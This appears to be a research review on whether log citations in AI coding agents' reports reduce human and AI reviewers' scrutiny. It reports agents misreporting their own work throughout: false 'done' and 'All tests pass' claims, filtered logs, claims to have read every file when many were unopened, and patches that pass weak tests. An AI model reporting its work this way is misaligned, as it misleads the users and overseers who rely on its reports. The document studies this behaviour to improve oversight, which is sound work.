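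In the other case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". It had a genuine result showing a healthy service, but that result listed an older commit (an earlier saved version of the code). Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

A log citation would have been more useful here, because the result contained the evidence against the claim. A reader who opened the log could have compared the commit listed there with the commit that contained the fix. But Git identifies commits by long strings of letters and digits, which few people remember. A reader looking for confirmation would have found the word "healthy" and would have needed a reason to check the identifier next to it.

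*From Evidence to Action* (2026) states the general rule that evidence applies only to the particular thing and state it describes. For instance, the amount of one charge on a customer's account can't justify refunding another just because the amounts match. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a case much like the one with the older commit. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

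Better protection against forged logs would not have helped in any of these cases. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues describe software that ties each claim to a source passage and to the run that produced the claim. The software rejected all 144 records the researchers had tampered with, but a simple word-matching check of whether the source supported the claim accepted all 16 claims they had worded to fool it. They expected this because they had deliberately kept the test for authenticity separate from the test for support.

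### Passing tests that establish too little

An agent can also choose what goes into a log before citing it. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and formatting, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. A reader who opened the log would have seen a short, genuine record. The warning sign was the filter in the command, which few people would read closely when the output looks fine.

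Sometimes a passing test doesn't establish the agent's claim, even when the agent ran the right test on the right version. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The "flush" command in Django's output wrapper should have sent waiting text out immediately, but it had no effect. A coding model changed the "write" command so that it flushed every time, and left the flush command broken. The project's official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point, so it passed because the write commands had flushed.

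When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called flush alone, flush did nothing. The patch also caused an error for outputs that allow writing but not flushing, which had worked before. A citation to the test log would have met every formal requirement, but a reader would have had to study both the test and the patch to see the fault. This single case shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

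A model can report a test result correctly and still exaggerate what it establishes. Gao also had two models write judgements from archived test records, some of which were incomplete. All 122 pass-or-fail verdicts they returned were correct, but 16 of the 128 planned outputs misreported facts, and 11 others got the facts right but claimed more than the records supported.

The tests an agent chooses to run may be weak evidence that its work is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, the agent's own last test passed in 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. By the formula in the previous section, a passing self-test appeared in about 77 per cent of stages with correct work and 70 per cent of stages with faulty work. The ratio is only 1.1, so a valid citation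 to such a test should have made a reader very slightly more confident.

A reader can learn something about whether a patch is correct from which test the log shows. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports on 893 runs of one model in which the agent's own test had passed. When the agent ran the test file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, 72 per cent of its patches passed the hidden tests, compared with 60 per cent when it ran other tests from the project. More than a quarter of the patches were therefore faulty even when the agent had passed the most relevant tests available to it.

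### Claims to have read everything

Some of the most misleading reports concern how much an agent has read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent, which is a generous standard.

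In most runs where an agent left files unread, its report did not say so. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent ended with a false claim to have read everything, and another 27.5 per cent ended with a report that did not disclose the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete runs that ended with a misleading report ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

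An AI judge sorted the incomplete runs into these categories. It nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again, but that consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were right. The tasks were unusually demanding, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to everyday coding.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 reviewed a payments service before release. It reported that it had read "all 221 modules" and that this was "not a sample". It had opened only 175, and one of the 46 it missed contained a defect the researchers had planted.

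The claim that the agent read every required file is hard to check by following citations. The agent could have attached 175 valid citations, one for each file it opened, and a reader who followed them all would have found no mistake. The log has no line for a file that the agent did not open. To test the claim, a reader needs a complete list of the required files from another source and has to compare it with the files that appear in the log as read.

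In *ClaimReceipt* (2026), Zhu and Chang make the same argument about records of AI experiments. No single record can show that a set is complete, so somebody has to set the list of expected records before the results are known. They did this for 30 trials, and when they withheld one final record, their software could no longer confirm that the set was complete.

A reader with such a list can do quite well without checking everything. Anyone who picked three of the 221 files at random and searched the log for each would have had about an even chance of picking at least one that the agent never opened:

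1 − (175/221 × 174/220 × 173/219) ≈ 0.51

Checking three of the agent's own citations would have had no chance of exposing the gap.

Even a record that covers every file may not show that the agent read them. On the same task, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". The statement was true, but the model had left 85 of the modules unopened, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. A citation to the compilation would have supported the report's wording while encouraging readers to conclude, wrongly, that the model had read every module.

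Some agents delegate part of a review to subagents, which are further copies of a model with their own session records. Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records separately to find out what the subagents had read.

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to use subagents and forbade others from using them. Of the incomplete reviews, 93.8 per cent were misleading with subagents and 80.7 per cent without. But far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents (195 of 600, against 342), so the share of all runs with misleading reports was lower with subagents, at about 31 per cent compared with 46 per cent without.

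False claims of a full review matter because the unread files may contain defects. Agents that made such claims missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of those admissions came from the difficult proof task, but their users at least knew that someone still had to check the rest.

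### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's log appears in its report. They used the 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat, so their evidence is not independent of Yang and colleagues'. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable log and a final message, the message referred to an average of 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

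This is less alarming than it sounds. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so such a report could not have scored above 7 per cent. They also counted only the last message of a session as the report, although earlier messages may have covered earlier work. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A short report is not necessarily misleading, but the agent chooses which actions to report and, if it cites its logs, which lines to cite.

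Some claims had no supporting action. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. Another said it had pushed its changes, but the log ended with commands that only display the state of the code. Requiring a log citation for every claim could help, because these agents would have no test run or push to cite. But the first agent could still cite its text search, and a page of test names might look convincing at a glance.

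Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had hoped to measure how many claims lacked support. They settled some claims with simple rules and used an AI adjudicator to check the rest against the actions in the log. To validate the adjudicator, they compared its verdicts on 99 claims with a human reader's. The reader found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the adjudicator accepted 37 of those. It rejected only 7 of the 36 that the reader found supported. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the researchers drew no conclusion from the adjudicator's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims were unsupported.

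The 37 errors in 63 come from a sample of only those claims that the simple rules could not settle, so they are not a general error rate. The comparison also rests on one set of human judgements, some of which may be wrong. But the result fits what Advani found with five AI judges on customer-service runs. The best judge scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the judges were more likely to rate a task complete when the agent's closing message sounded confident. In both studies, AI reviewers accepted false claims despite having records to check them against.

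None of the three main studies measured whether people make the same mistake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had no participants, and Smyth and colleagues used an AI judge to assess the reports. Yang and colleagues classified only claims that users had questioned, so their study can't show how many similar claims other users accepted. Codex also accounts for only 3.6 per cent of the sessions in SWE-chat, so even a study of how those users reacted would provide little evidence about reports that cite their logs.

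## Do people reviewing agents' work miss errors when evidence is attached?

In two of the studies just described, AI judges accepted false claims that a task was complete, even though they could check the claims against the records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do at a similar job. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites, runs code and handles files for its user. It displays a trace with its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots of the pages it visits.

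### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could follow its progress in the trace or in a live view of the browser. Three tasks were the same for everyone: put a pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants and the agent together finished 31 attempts at these tasks and got 16 wrong.

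One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log entry was the agent's description of its own actions, not a record of the cart's contents.

The aquarium task went wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant realised that the agent was not using the official website, said that this defeated the purpose, and trusted it anyway.

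### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

The second study compared three types of summary of a finished task. Participants saw one of them beside the agent's answer to a question, such as which hikes met certain conditions. The first summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text with underlined phrases that opened screenshots, a form of log citation. The third was a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available.

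For each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. They could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information. The researchers accepted this last response as a valid verdict on some tasks.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
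| Text citing screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

People judged wrong answers most accurately with the checklist, but its lead over the flowchart was only six judgements. Each design also used different questions, so the flowchart's errors may have been the hardest to spot. If the checklist did help, it may have done so by making people work harder. They spent the longest on wrong answers when using it, and they went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text.

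In writing about their mistakes, six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, and four pointed to the presence of evidence. One of the four wrote, "I can see the relevant pieces of information that I would've relied on". Another wrote that the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

These comments are the most direct sign so far that evidence can make an agent's wrong answer more convincing. They don't prove that it did, because people often misjudge what persuaded them, and someone who already believed the answer would naturally mention the evidence beside it. The four were also looking at that evidence, whereas most readers of search answers never open a source. Some participants opened only one of several screenshots behind a claim, and some thought they had checked thoroughly when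 they had missed something.

One participant objected that citations lead a reader only to the pages the agent used. A reader who follows them can check whether the agent read a page correctly, but won't learn that another page contradicts it.

### More evidence, and more confidence in wrong answers

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display and compared it with Magentic-UI's own. Magentic-UI's display included the full trace, every screenshot, and icons that linked steps to screenshots. The new display added highlights on the relevant text and images, links to the websites, a short summary of the agent's path, and a checklist with each item linked to its evidence.

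Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each display and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which removes the main weakness of the second study.

Participants were only slightly more accurate with the new display, judging 77 per cent of answers correctly (37 of 48) compared with 73 per cent (35 of 48) with the original. The published averages imply that they were no better at finding errors, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They improved only because they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one.

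Their confidence changed more. The numbers of judgements below also follow from the published averages.

| Verdict | Mean confidence, original display | Mean confidence, new display | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | 22 and 24 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 11 and 11 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 | 13 and 13 |
| Rejected a right answer | 1.50 | none | 2 and 0 |

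With the original display, people were much less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but with the new display they were about equally confident in both. This could matter because a reviewer who feels unsure may look again or ask a colleague.

The researchers express the rise from 3.64 to 4.82 as a Hedges' g of 0.85. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings, here about 1.34 points, and then shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

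g ≈ 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85

By convention, a g above 0.8 counts as a large effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.85 means the average rating with the new display is higher than about 80 per cent of the ratings with the original.

But the 95 per cent interval for the new display's effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which is from almost nothing to about 2.5 points on the confidence scale. The study is too imprecise to show whether the true effect is closer to no practical difference or to making people who doubt a wrong answer nearly certain of it.

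Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 22 ratings from only 12 people as independent. Of the nine intervals reported for differences between the displays, it is the only one that excludes zero. If there were no real differences, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such interval about 37 per cent of the time.

According to the abstract, the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors. The average time fell from 271 to 230 seconds when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, but the interval for that difference includes zero, so the design may not have saved time. The interval for accuracy is also wide (−0.52 to 0.94), so the design could have made people better or worse at judging answers.

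More fundamentally, both displays had screenshots, so the study compares only two ways of showing evidence. Because none of the three studies had a group that saw just the agent's answer, we can't tell whether participants would have caught more or fewer errors without evidence. The presence effect for log citations therefore remains unmeasured.

The new display also included check marks, and the extra confidence may have come from these rather than from the screenshots, as the researchers suspect. They wrote the display's annotations by hand, following the agent's own account even where it was wrong. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the display put a green check mark beside that requirement and linked it to a real screenshot. This is fairly realistic, since an agent that has made a mistake will probably cite something in support of it.

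Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could verify particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A reviewer has the same difficulty checking an agent's claim to have read all 221 files.

### What code reviewers say they need

Programmers who review pull requests make this kind of decision every day, often with test results attached. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review them. The researchers recruited respondents by emailing people active in open-source projects and advertising on LinkedIn. About 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. Respondents answered most questions twice, first about human-written pull requests and then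 about AI-written ones.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers. These appear to come from the same survey, since the numbers of respondents and their countries and experience are identical, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The last two rows below come from the second paper and concern changes that have passed a project's automated checks. A refactor reorganises code without altering what it does.

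| Reviewers who say they would | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Treat tests of the risky behaviour as enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Treat their own reasoning through critical cases as enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Block approval while part of the change is uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Probably accept a documentation change without more explanation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
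| Probably accept a refactor without more explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Respondents said they look at tests more often when AI wrote the code, but are less often satisfied by them. These answers are compatible because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough to decide whether to merge it. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

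If reviewers really behave like this, a link to a passing test should not make them much less careful. It might even lead to more scrutiny, because many of them treat evidence as a condition for starting a review. About two thirds (66.5 per cent) said they want tests or other automated checks to pass before they begin on an AI-written pull request, and 51.0 per cent said they are more likely to postpone or skip one that changes behaviour but has no tests.

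They asked for much more than a log of passing tests, including instructions to reproduce a bug, tests that fail before the change and pass after it, performance measurements and screenshots. Many also wanted to know who would maintain the code. A test that first fails and then passes is better evidence than a pass alone, because the initial failure shows that the test can detect the problem.

Rahman and colleagues interpret the answers with an argument much like the salesman inference. A fluent description used to suggest that the contributor understood the change, but an AI system can now write one with almost no effort. When respondents rated what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, 82.4 per cent gave high marks to a professional response to feedback, which is harder to fake, and 81.2 per cent to testing evidence. The second figure is a little surprising, since an agent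 can also write and run tests easily.

These answers are self-reported, and few reviewers would want to admit that they approve code because a log looked convincing. The survey also put the two versions of each question on the same page, always with the human version first, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the contrast. Even in these self-reports, running the code ranked only fifth among eight activities by time spent reviewing AI-written pull requests, though that was higher than its rank for human-written ones.

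### What the records of code review show

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They found no recorded review for 61.4 per cent. Another 22.7 per cent had reviews only from AI agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9 per cent.

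In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1 per cent of those by agents and 30.8 per cent of those by humans. This comparison doesn't support the conclusion that people are more likely to approve agents' work unchecked. Many projects evidently leave little trace of human review, whoever wrote the code. The form of review differed more. About 26 per cent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written ones.

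The counts also measure scrutiny poorly. A pull request counts as unreviewed if a maintainer reads every line and approves it without commenting, but as reviewed by a human if the maintainer only glances at it and types "lgtm" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have inspected pull requests without commenting.

The survey and the records therefore don't directly contradict each other, since reviewers might take part equally often but look harder when they do. Rahman and colleagues summarise an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code, though worse code would also need more rounds. But they also report an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a human or by AI. The label made no statistically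 supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The extra caution that people describe may not appear when they review a particular piece of code.

None of this work compares pull requests that include logs with those that don't. The closest study is *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), which links the style of agents' descriptions to how people responded. It uses the same 33,596 pull requests and measures how often each of five agents used headers, lists, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases. Only OpenAI's Codex used headers and lists frequently. It also had the highest merge rate, at 82.6 per cent, and half of its finished pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute. GitHub Copilot's merge rate was 43.0 per cent, and its median time to close or merge was 13 hours.

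Watanabe and colleagues conclude that better-organised descriptions are associated with faster reviews. But they compared five agents that differ in many other ways, and they acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the pattern.

The study measured formatting and did not record whether a description contained test results or logs. Its figures therefore can't show that log citations get code merged with little scrutiny, even though OpenAI trained Codex to cite terminal logs. The median of one minute also suggests that many users had made up their minds before the pull request existed, perhaps after reading the changes in Codex.

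Merge rates also depend on the type of work. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accept documentation changes more readily than most other changes, so an agent that mostly edits documentation would have a high merge rate however closely people read its code. Task type can't fully explain Codex's lead, because Codex also led in most of the separate task categories.

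### Why a higher merge rate would not mean less scrutiny

Projects could easily merge more of the pull requests that cite test logs even if reviewers checked them as closely as any others, because agents whose tests pass have more to cite and have often written better code.

Reviewers can merge pull requests with logs more often even if they catch errors equally well with and without logs. Suppose 90 of 100 pull requests with logs are sound, compared with 60 of 100 without, and reviewers merge all the sound ones and catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones in each group. They would merge 92 of those with logs (90 sound and 2 faulty) and 68 of those without (60 sound and 8 faulty), a gap of 24 percentage points.

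If the logs made reviewers complacent, so that they caught only 40 per cent of the faulty pull requests with logs, they would merge 90 sound pull requests and 6 faulty ones. The merge rate would rise by just 4 points, to 96 per cent, while the number of faulty merges would triple from 2 to 6. A merge rate mostly reflects how good the code is, so it can hide a serious drop in scrutiny. To measure the drop, researchers would need to know which pull requests were faulty and count how many of the faulty ones were merged.

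In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for agents' descriptions that don't match the code. They scored 23,247 pull requests automatically, for example by checking whether a description that mentioned tests came with any changed test files, and flagged 406 (1.7 per cent) as badly mismatched. In a closer reading of 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, the most common fault was claiming changes that were not in the code.

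Projects merged 28.3 per cent of the pull requests flagged as misleading and 80.0 per cent of the rest. The flagged ones received fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). Comment counts seem a poor measure of scrutiny here, since many of the flagged pull requests probably took only a glance to reject. Some were presumably unfinished drafts, because Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

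Copilot accounts for much of the gap in merge rates. It produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects merged only eight of those. Excluding Copilot, projects merged about 62 per cent of flagged pull requests and about 82 per cent of the others. Mismatch was also still significantly associated with rejection after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so reviewers may well have responded to the mismatch or to some fault that came with it.

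People still merged 115 of the flagged pull requests. Some reviewers may have believed a false description. Others may have noticed the error but merged the code because it was good. About a quarter of the flags were probably false alarms, judging from a sample the researchers checked by hand. The repository records a merge in all three cases.

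## How far do the findings on search answers carry over to agent logs?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attaches log citations to true and false completion claims and measures how often people accept the claims. Any conclusion about how log citations affect scrutiny is therefore an inference from the studies of search answers and from a few experiments that resemble the missing one.

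One of these, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), used language models instead of people to judge coding agents' patches. The models saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's report, or the patch with a placebo text. Adding the report did not make them accept more faulty patches, and the data rule out an average increase of more than about 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. This result may not apply to people reading log citations, because a report is not a log citation and language models don't share a person's wish to finish quickly.

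### A passing check and a hidden defect

The closest experiment with people used automatic code checks instead of citations, and passing them was genuine but insufficient evidence that the code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning an error that the checks did not catch. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

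Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant ran some test cases and the checks, and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Most participants looked further than the required check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got in a first round of three tasks and a second round after participants had seen their results.

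| Stage reached on silent defects | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

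This supports the idea that a genuine but insufficient result can accompany a confident mistake, but it doesn't show that the result caused the mistake, because everyone had the same kind of check. Without a passing check, people might have tested more carefully or missed just as many defects.

### Reasons to expect the same effect

A log usually takes longer to check than a web page. The SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contain 355,942 tool calls, or about 65 for each session with a log, and a single test run can print hundreds of lines. By the cost-of-checking rule, readers need less confidence in a claim to justify skipping a longer check. Earlier studies they summarise found that developers mostly rely on summaries and spot checks. A citation to a few lines of the log makes only those lines quicker to check.

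Logs are also technical, and people defer to agents on technical matters they don't understand. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". A reader in that position can see "passed" in a log and learn very little about whether the test was the right one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively.

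Timing may also matter, because a completion report arrives when the job seems to be over, often after the user has turned to something else. In 12 preliminary interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked, and another said they didn't go through much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". People who delegate a task may only want to hear that it is finished, while people using a search engine at least want to read the answer.

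A false completion claim can also affect later work. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent resuming a long task may have only the previous session's report as a record of what was done. If the user accepts a false "done", the next agent may proceed as if the work were finished.

### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

Developers can check an agent's claims by running the code, while most readers of search answers have no such check. This is probably the best argument against applying the search findings to agent logs. A person who reads that a website works can open it, and if the page is blank, they won't believe the log. But running the code exposes only failures that the chosen input triggers. Participants in the Python experiment could run anything they liked, and they still missed most of the silent defects.

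Developers also suffer when they accept bad work, whereas participants in most of the search experiments lost nothing. People seem to check more when they have an incentive to. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) reports that incentives improved people's ability to spot misattributed news images and their efforts to verify them. One of the Python programmers said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work, so the experiment may understate how careful developers are in their jobs. But sometimes someone else has to repair the code a developer accepts, which may weaken the developer's incentive to check it.

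Feedback is also faster with agents than with search. A broken build may show up within minutes, while a reader may never find out that a search answer was wrong. In the Python experiment, the share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent after they had seen their first results, and the improvement remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspicion of the experiment rather than of agents, as one participant concluded from the results that there "might be a trap in the questions".

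Their confidence hardly changed, however, averaging 4.17 out of 5 on silent defects in the first round and 4.09 in the second. The researchers also told participants about defects that would otherwise have stayed hidden. At work, a mistake in how a program handles refunds may not surface until a customer complains, by which time the developer has accepted many more reports.

People who use the same agent repeatedly might learn which of its claims to doubt, or they might stop checking after a run of successes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The drop suggests that wariness may not last long, though its size is very uncertain because only six people contributed to the second figure. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more defects.

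Finally, developers may know where logs come from. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that the software running the agent records each tool call, and the agent doesn't write the record. A developer who knows this has good reason to believe that the cited command ran, which is more than a reader can assume about a chatbot's description of a web page. This should make developers more sceptical of the agent's report than of the log, but it could also make them too ready to believe a report because its log is real.

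These arguments suggest that the effect depends on how noticeable a failure is. A citation in a log probably makes little difference if the failure is obvious as soon as somebody uses the result. But when the failure is silent, developers lose much of the advantage of running the code and getting quick feedback, which leaves them in much the same position as someone reading a search answer.

### When a genuine record looks like proof

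Log citations could raise trust more than web citations do if people take a log's authenticity as a sign that it supports the claim. Products may soon advertise authenticity more openly. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party receiving an agent's action attest to it in a receipt, and lists several similar projects. Such a receipt can show that a record is unaltered. But as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains for signed images, a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the record's contents are true.

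A rough calculation shows how little a seal of authenticity should add to a reader's confidence. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 completion claims are true. Only 13 of the 339 challenged claims that Yang and colleagues classified misreported an action itself. If a seal eliminated that share of the 20 false claims, about 19.2 would remain, and

80 / (80 + 19.2) ≈ 0.806.

The reader's confidence should therefore rise from 80 to about 81 per cent. If such claims were five times as common, it should rise only to about 83 per cent. A much larger rise would suggest that people were treating the seal as evidence of something it can't show.

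Web browsers offer the best-known example of this mistake. The padlock beside a web address means that the connection is encrypted, so outsiders can't easily read or alter the data, but a fraudulent shop can have one too. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 US adults a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would probably continue with an order. With the padlock, 74 per cent said yes, compared with 50 per cent with no icon and 53 per cent with a neutral settings icon.

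Only 11 per cent of respondents took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of those who understood it.

The 24-point gap is far larger than any in the experiments on search citations, but a new seal on a log would probably have less effect than the padlock did. People had seen the padlock for decades, so its absence may have alarmed them more than its presence reassured them. The order was also hypothetical, and the questions about security prompted people to look for security symbols.

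The shop was legitimate, so the survey doesn't show that the padlock helps fraud. As evidence that it does, von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, a phishing experiment on 266 users by Ma, Reynolds and colleagues. More people clicked the fraudulent links or entered passwords when they saw signs of a secure connection. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that Google later decided to replace Chrome's padlock with the settings icon, citing the finding that only 11 per cent of people understood the padlock.

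Content credentials are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. They are a closer match to log citations because people can open the attached record. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, had 595 people in the US and UK rate nine social media posts, first without credentials and then with them. Each post came with a claim about what it showed, and four of the nine claims were false.

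The results seem to count against the idea that seals mislead people. When all the credentials appeared normal, they lowered trust in the four posts with false claims by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Two of these posts were composites of several pictures, and their credentials showed the originals. Belief in the false claims about the composites fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points.

The other two false claims were about uncomposited pictures. One was a real photograph of a meteor passing a volcano, which circulated with the claim that the meteor had fallen in. This is like a genuine log attached to a claim it doesn't establish, and here the credentials seem to have done harm. For the two uncomposited posts in the "lifestyle" category, belief in the claims rose by an average of 0.21 points, but people's judgements did not become more accurate on average. Both results can hold only if one claim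 was true, the other was false, and belief in each rose by about 0.21 points.

The rise for the false claim has a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.35. It concerns one post, and no group rated the posts twice without credentials, so a second look may explain part of the change. Still, it fits the researchers' conclusion that people confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the content. Credentials marked "invalid" lowered trust in posts with true claims by 1.14 points, which also fits that conclusion.

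The agent cases described earlier differ in the same way as the composites and the volcano. The log that listed the older commit could have exposed the false claim, much as the credentials exposed a composite. A seal on the log of the push to the wrong branch could only have made "Done" seem more trustworthy.

Other studies of seals have found mixed effects on trust. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports that credentials made news images seem more credible in a sample of 6,114 people from the US, UK and Norway. But *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which Twitter's verification badges did not make posts more believable. Those badges identify an account but contain no evidence about a particular post, and people may have understood that. A sealed test log looks much more like evidence for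 the sentence beside it.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

To test whether log citations reduce scrutiny, researchers would need to vary the citation while keeping the claim and the code the same. Suppose an agent reports that refunds now work in a shop's billing program. The claim would be true in one version and false in the other, where the program ignores refunds on cancelled orders. Each version would appear with one of four reports.

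| Report | What the cited log shows |
|---|---|
| No log citation | Nothing to open |
| Supporting log | Passing tests for ordinary refunds and for refunds on cancelled orders |
| Genuine but insufficient log | A passing test for ordinary refunds only |
| Irrelevant log | Output from a program that tidies the code's layout |

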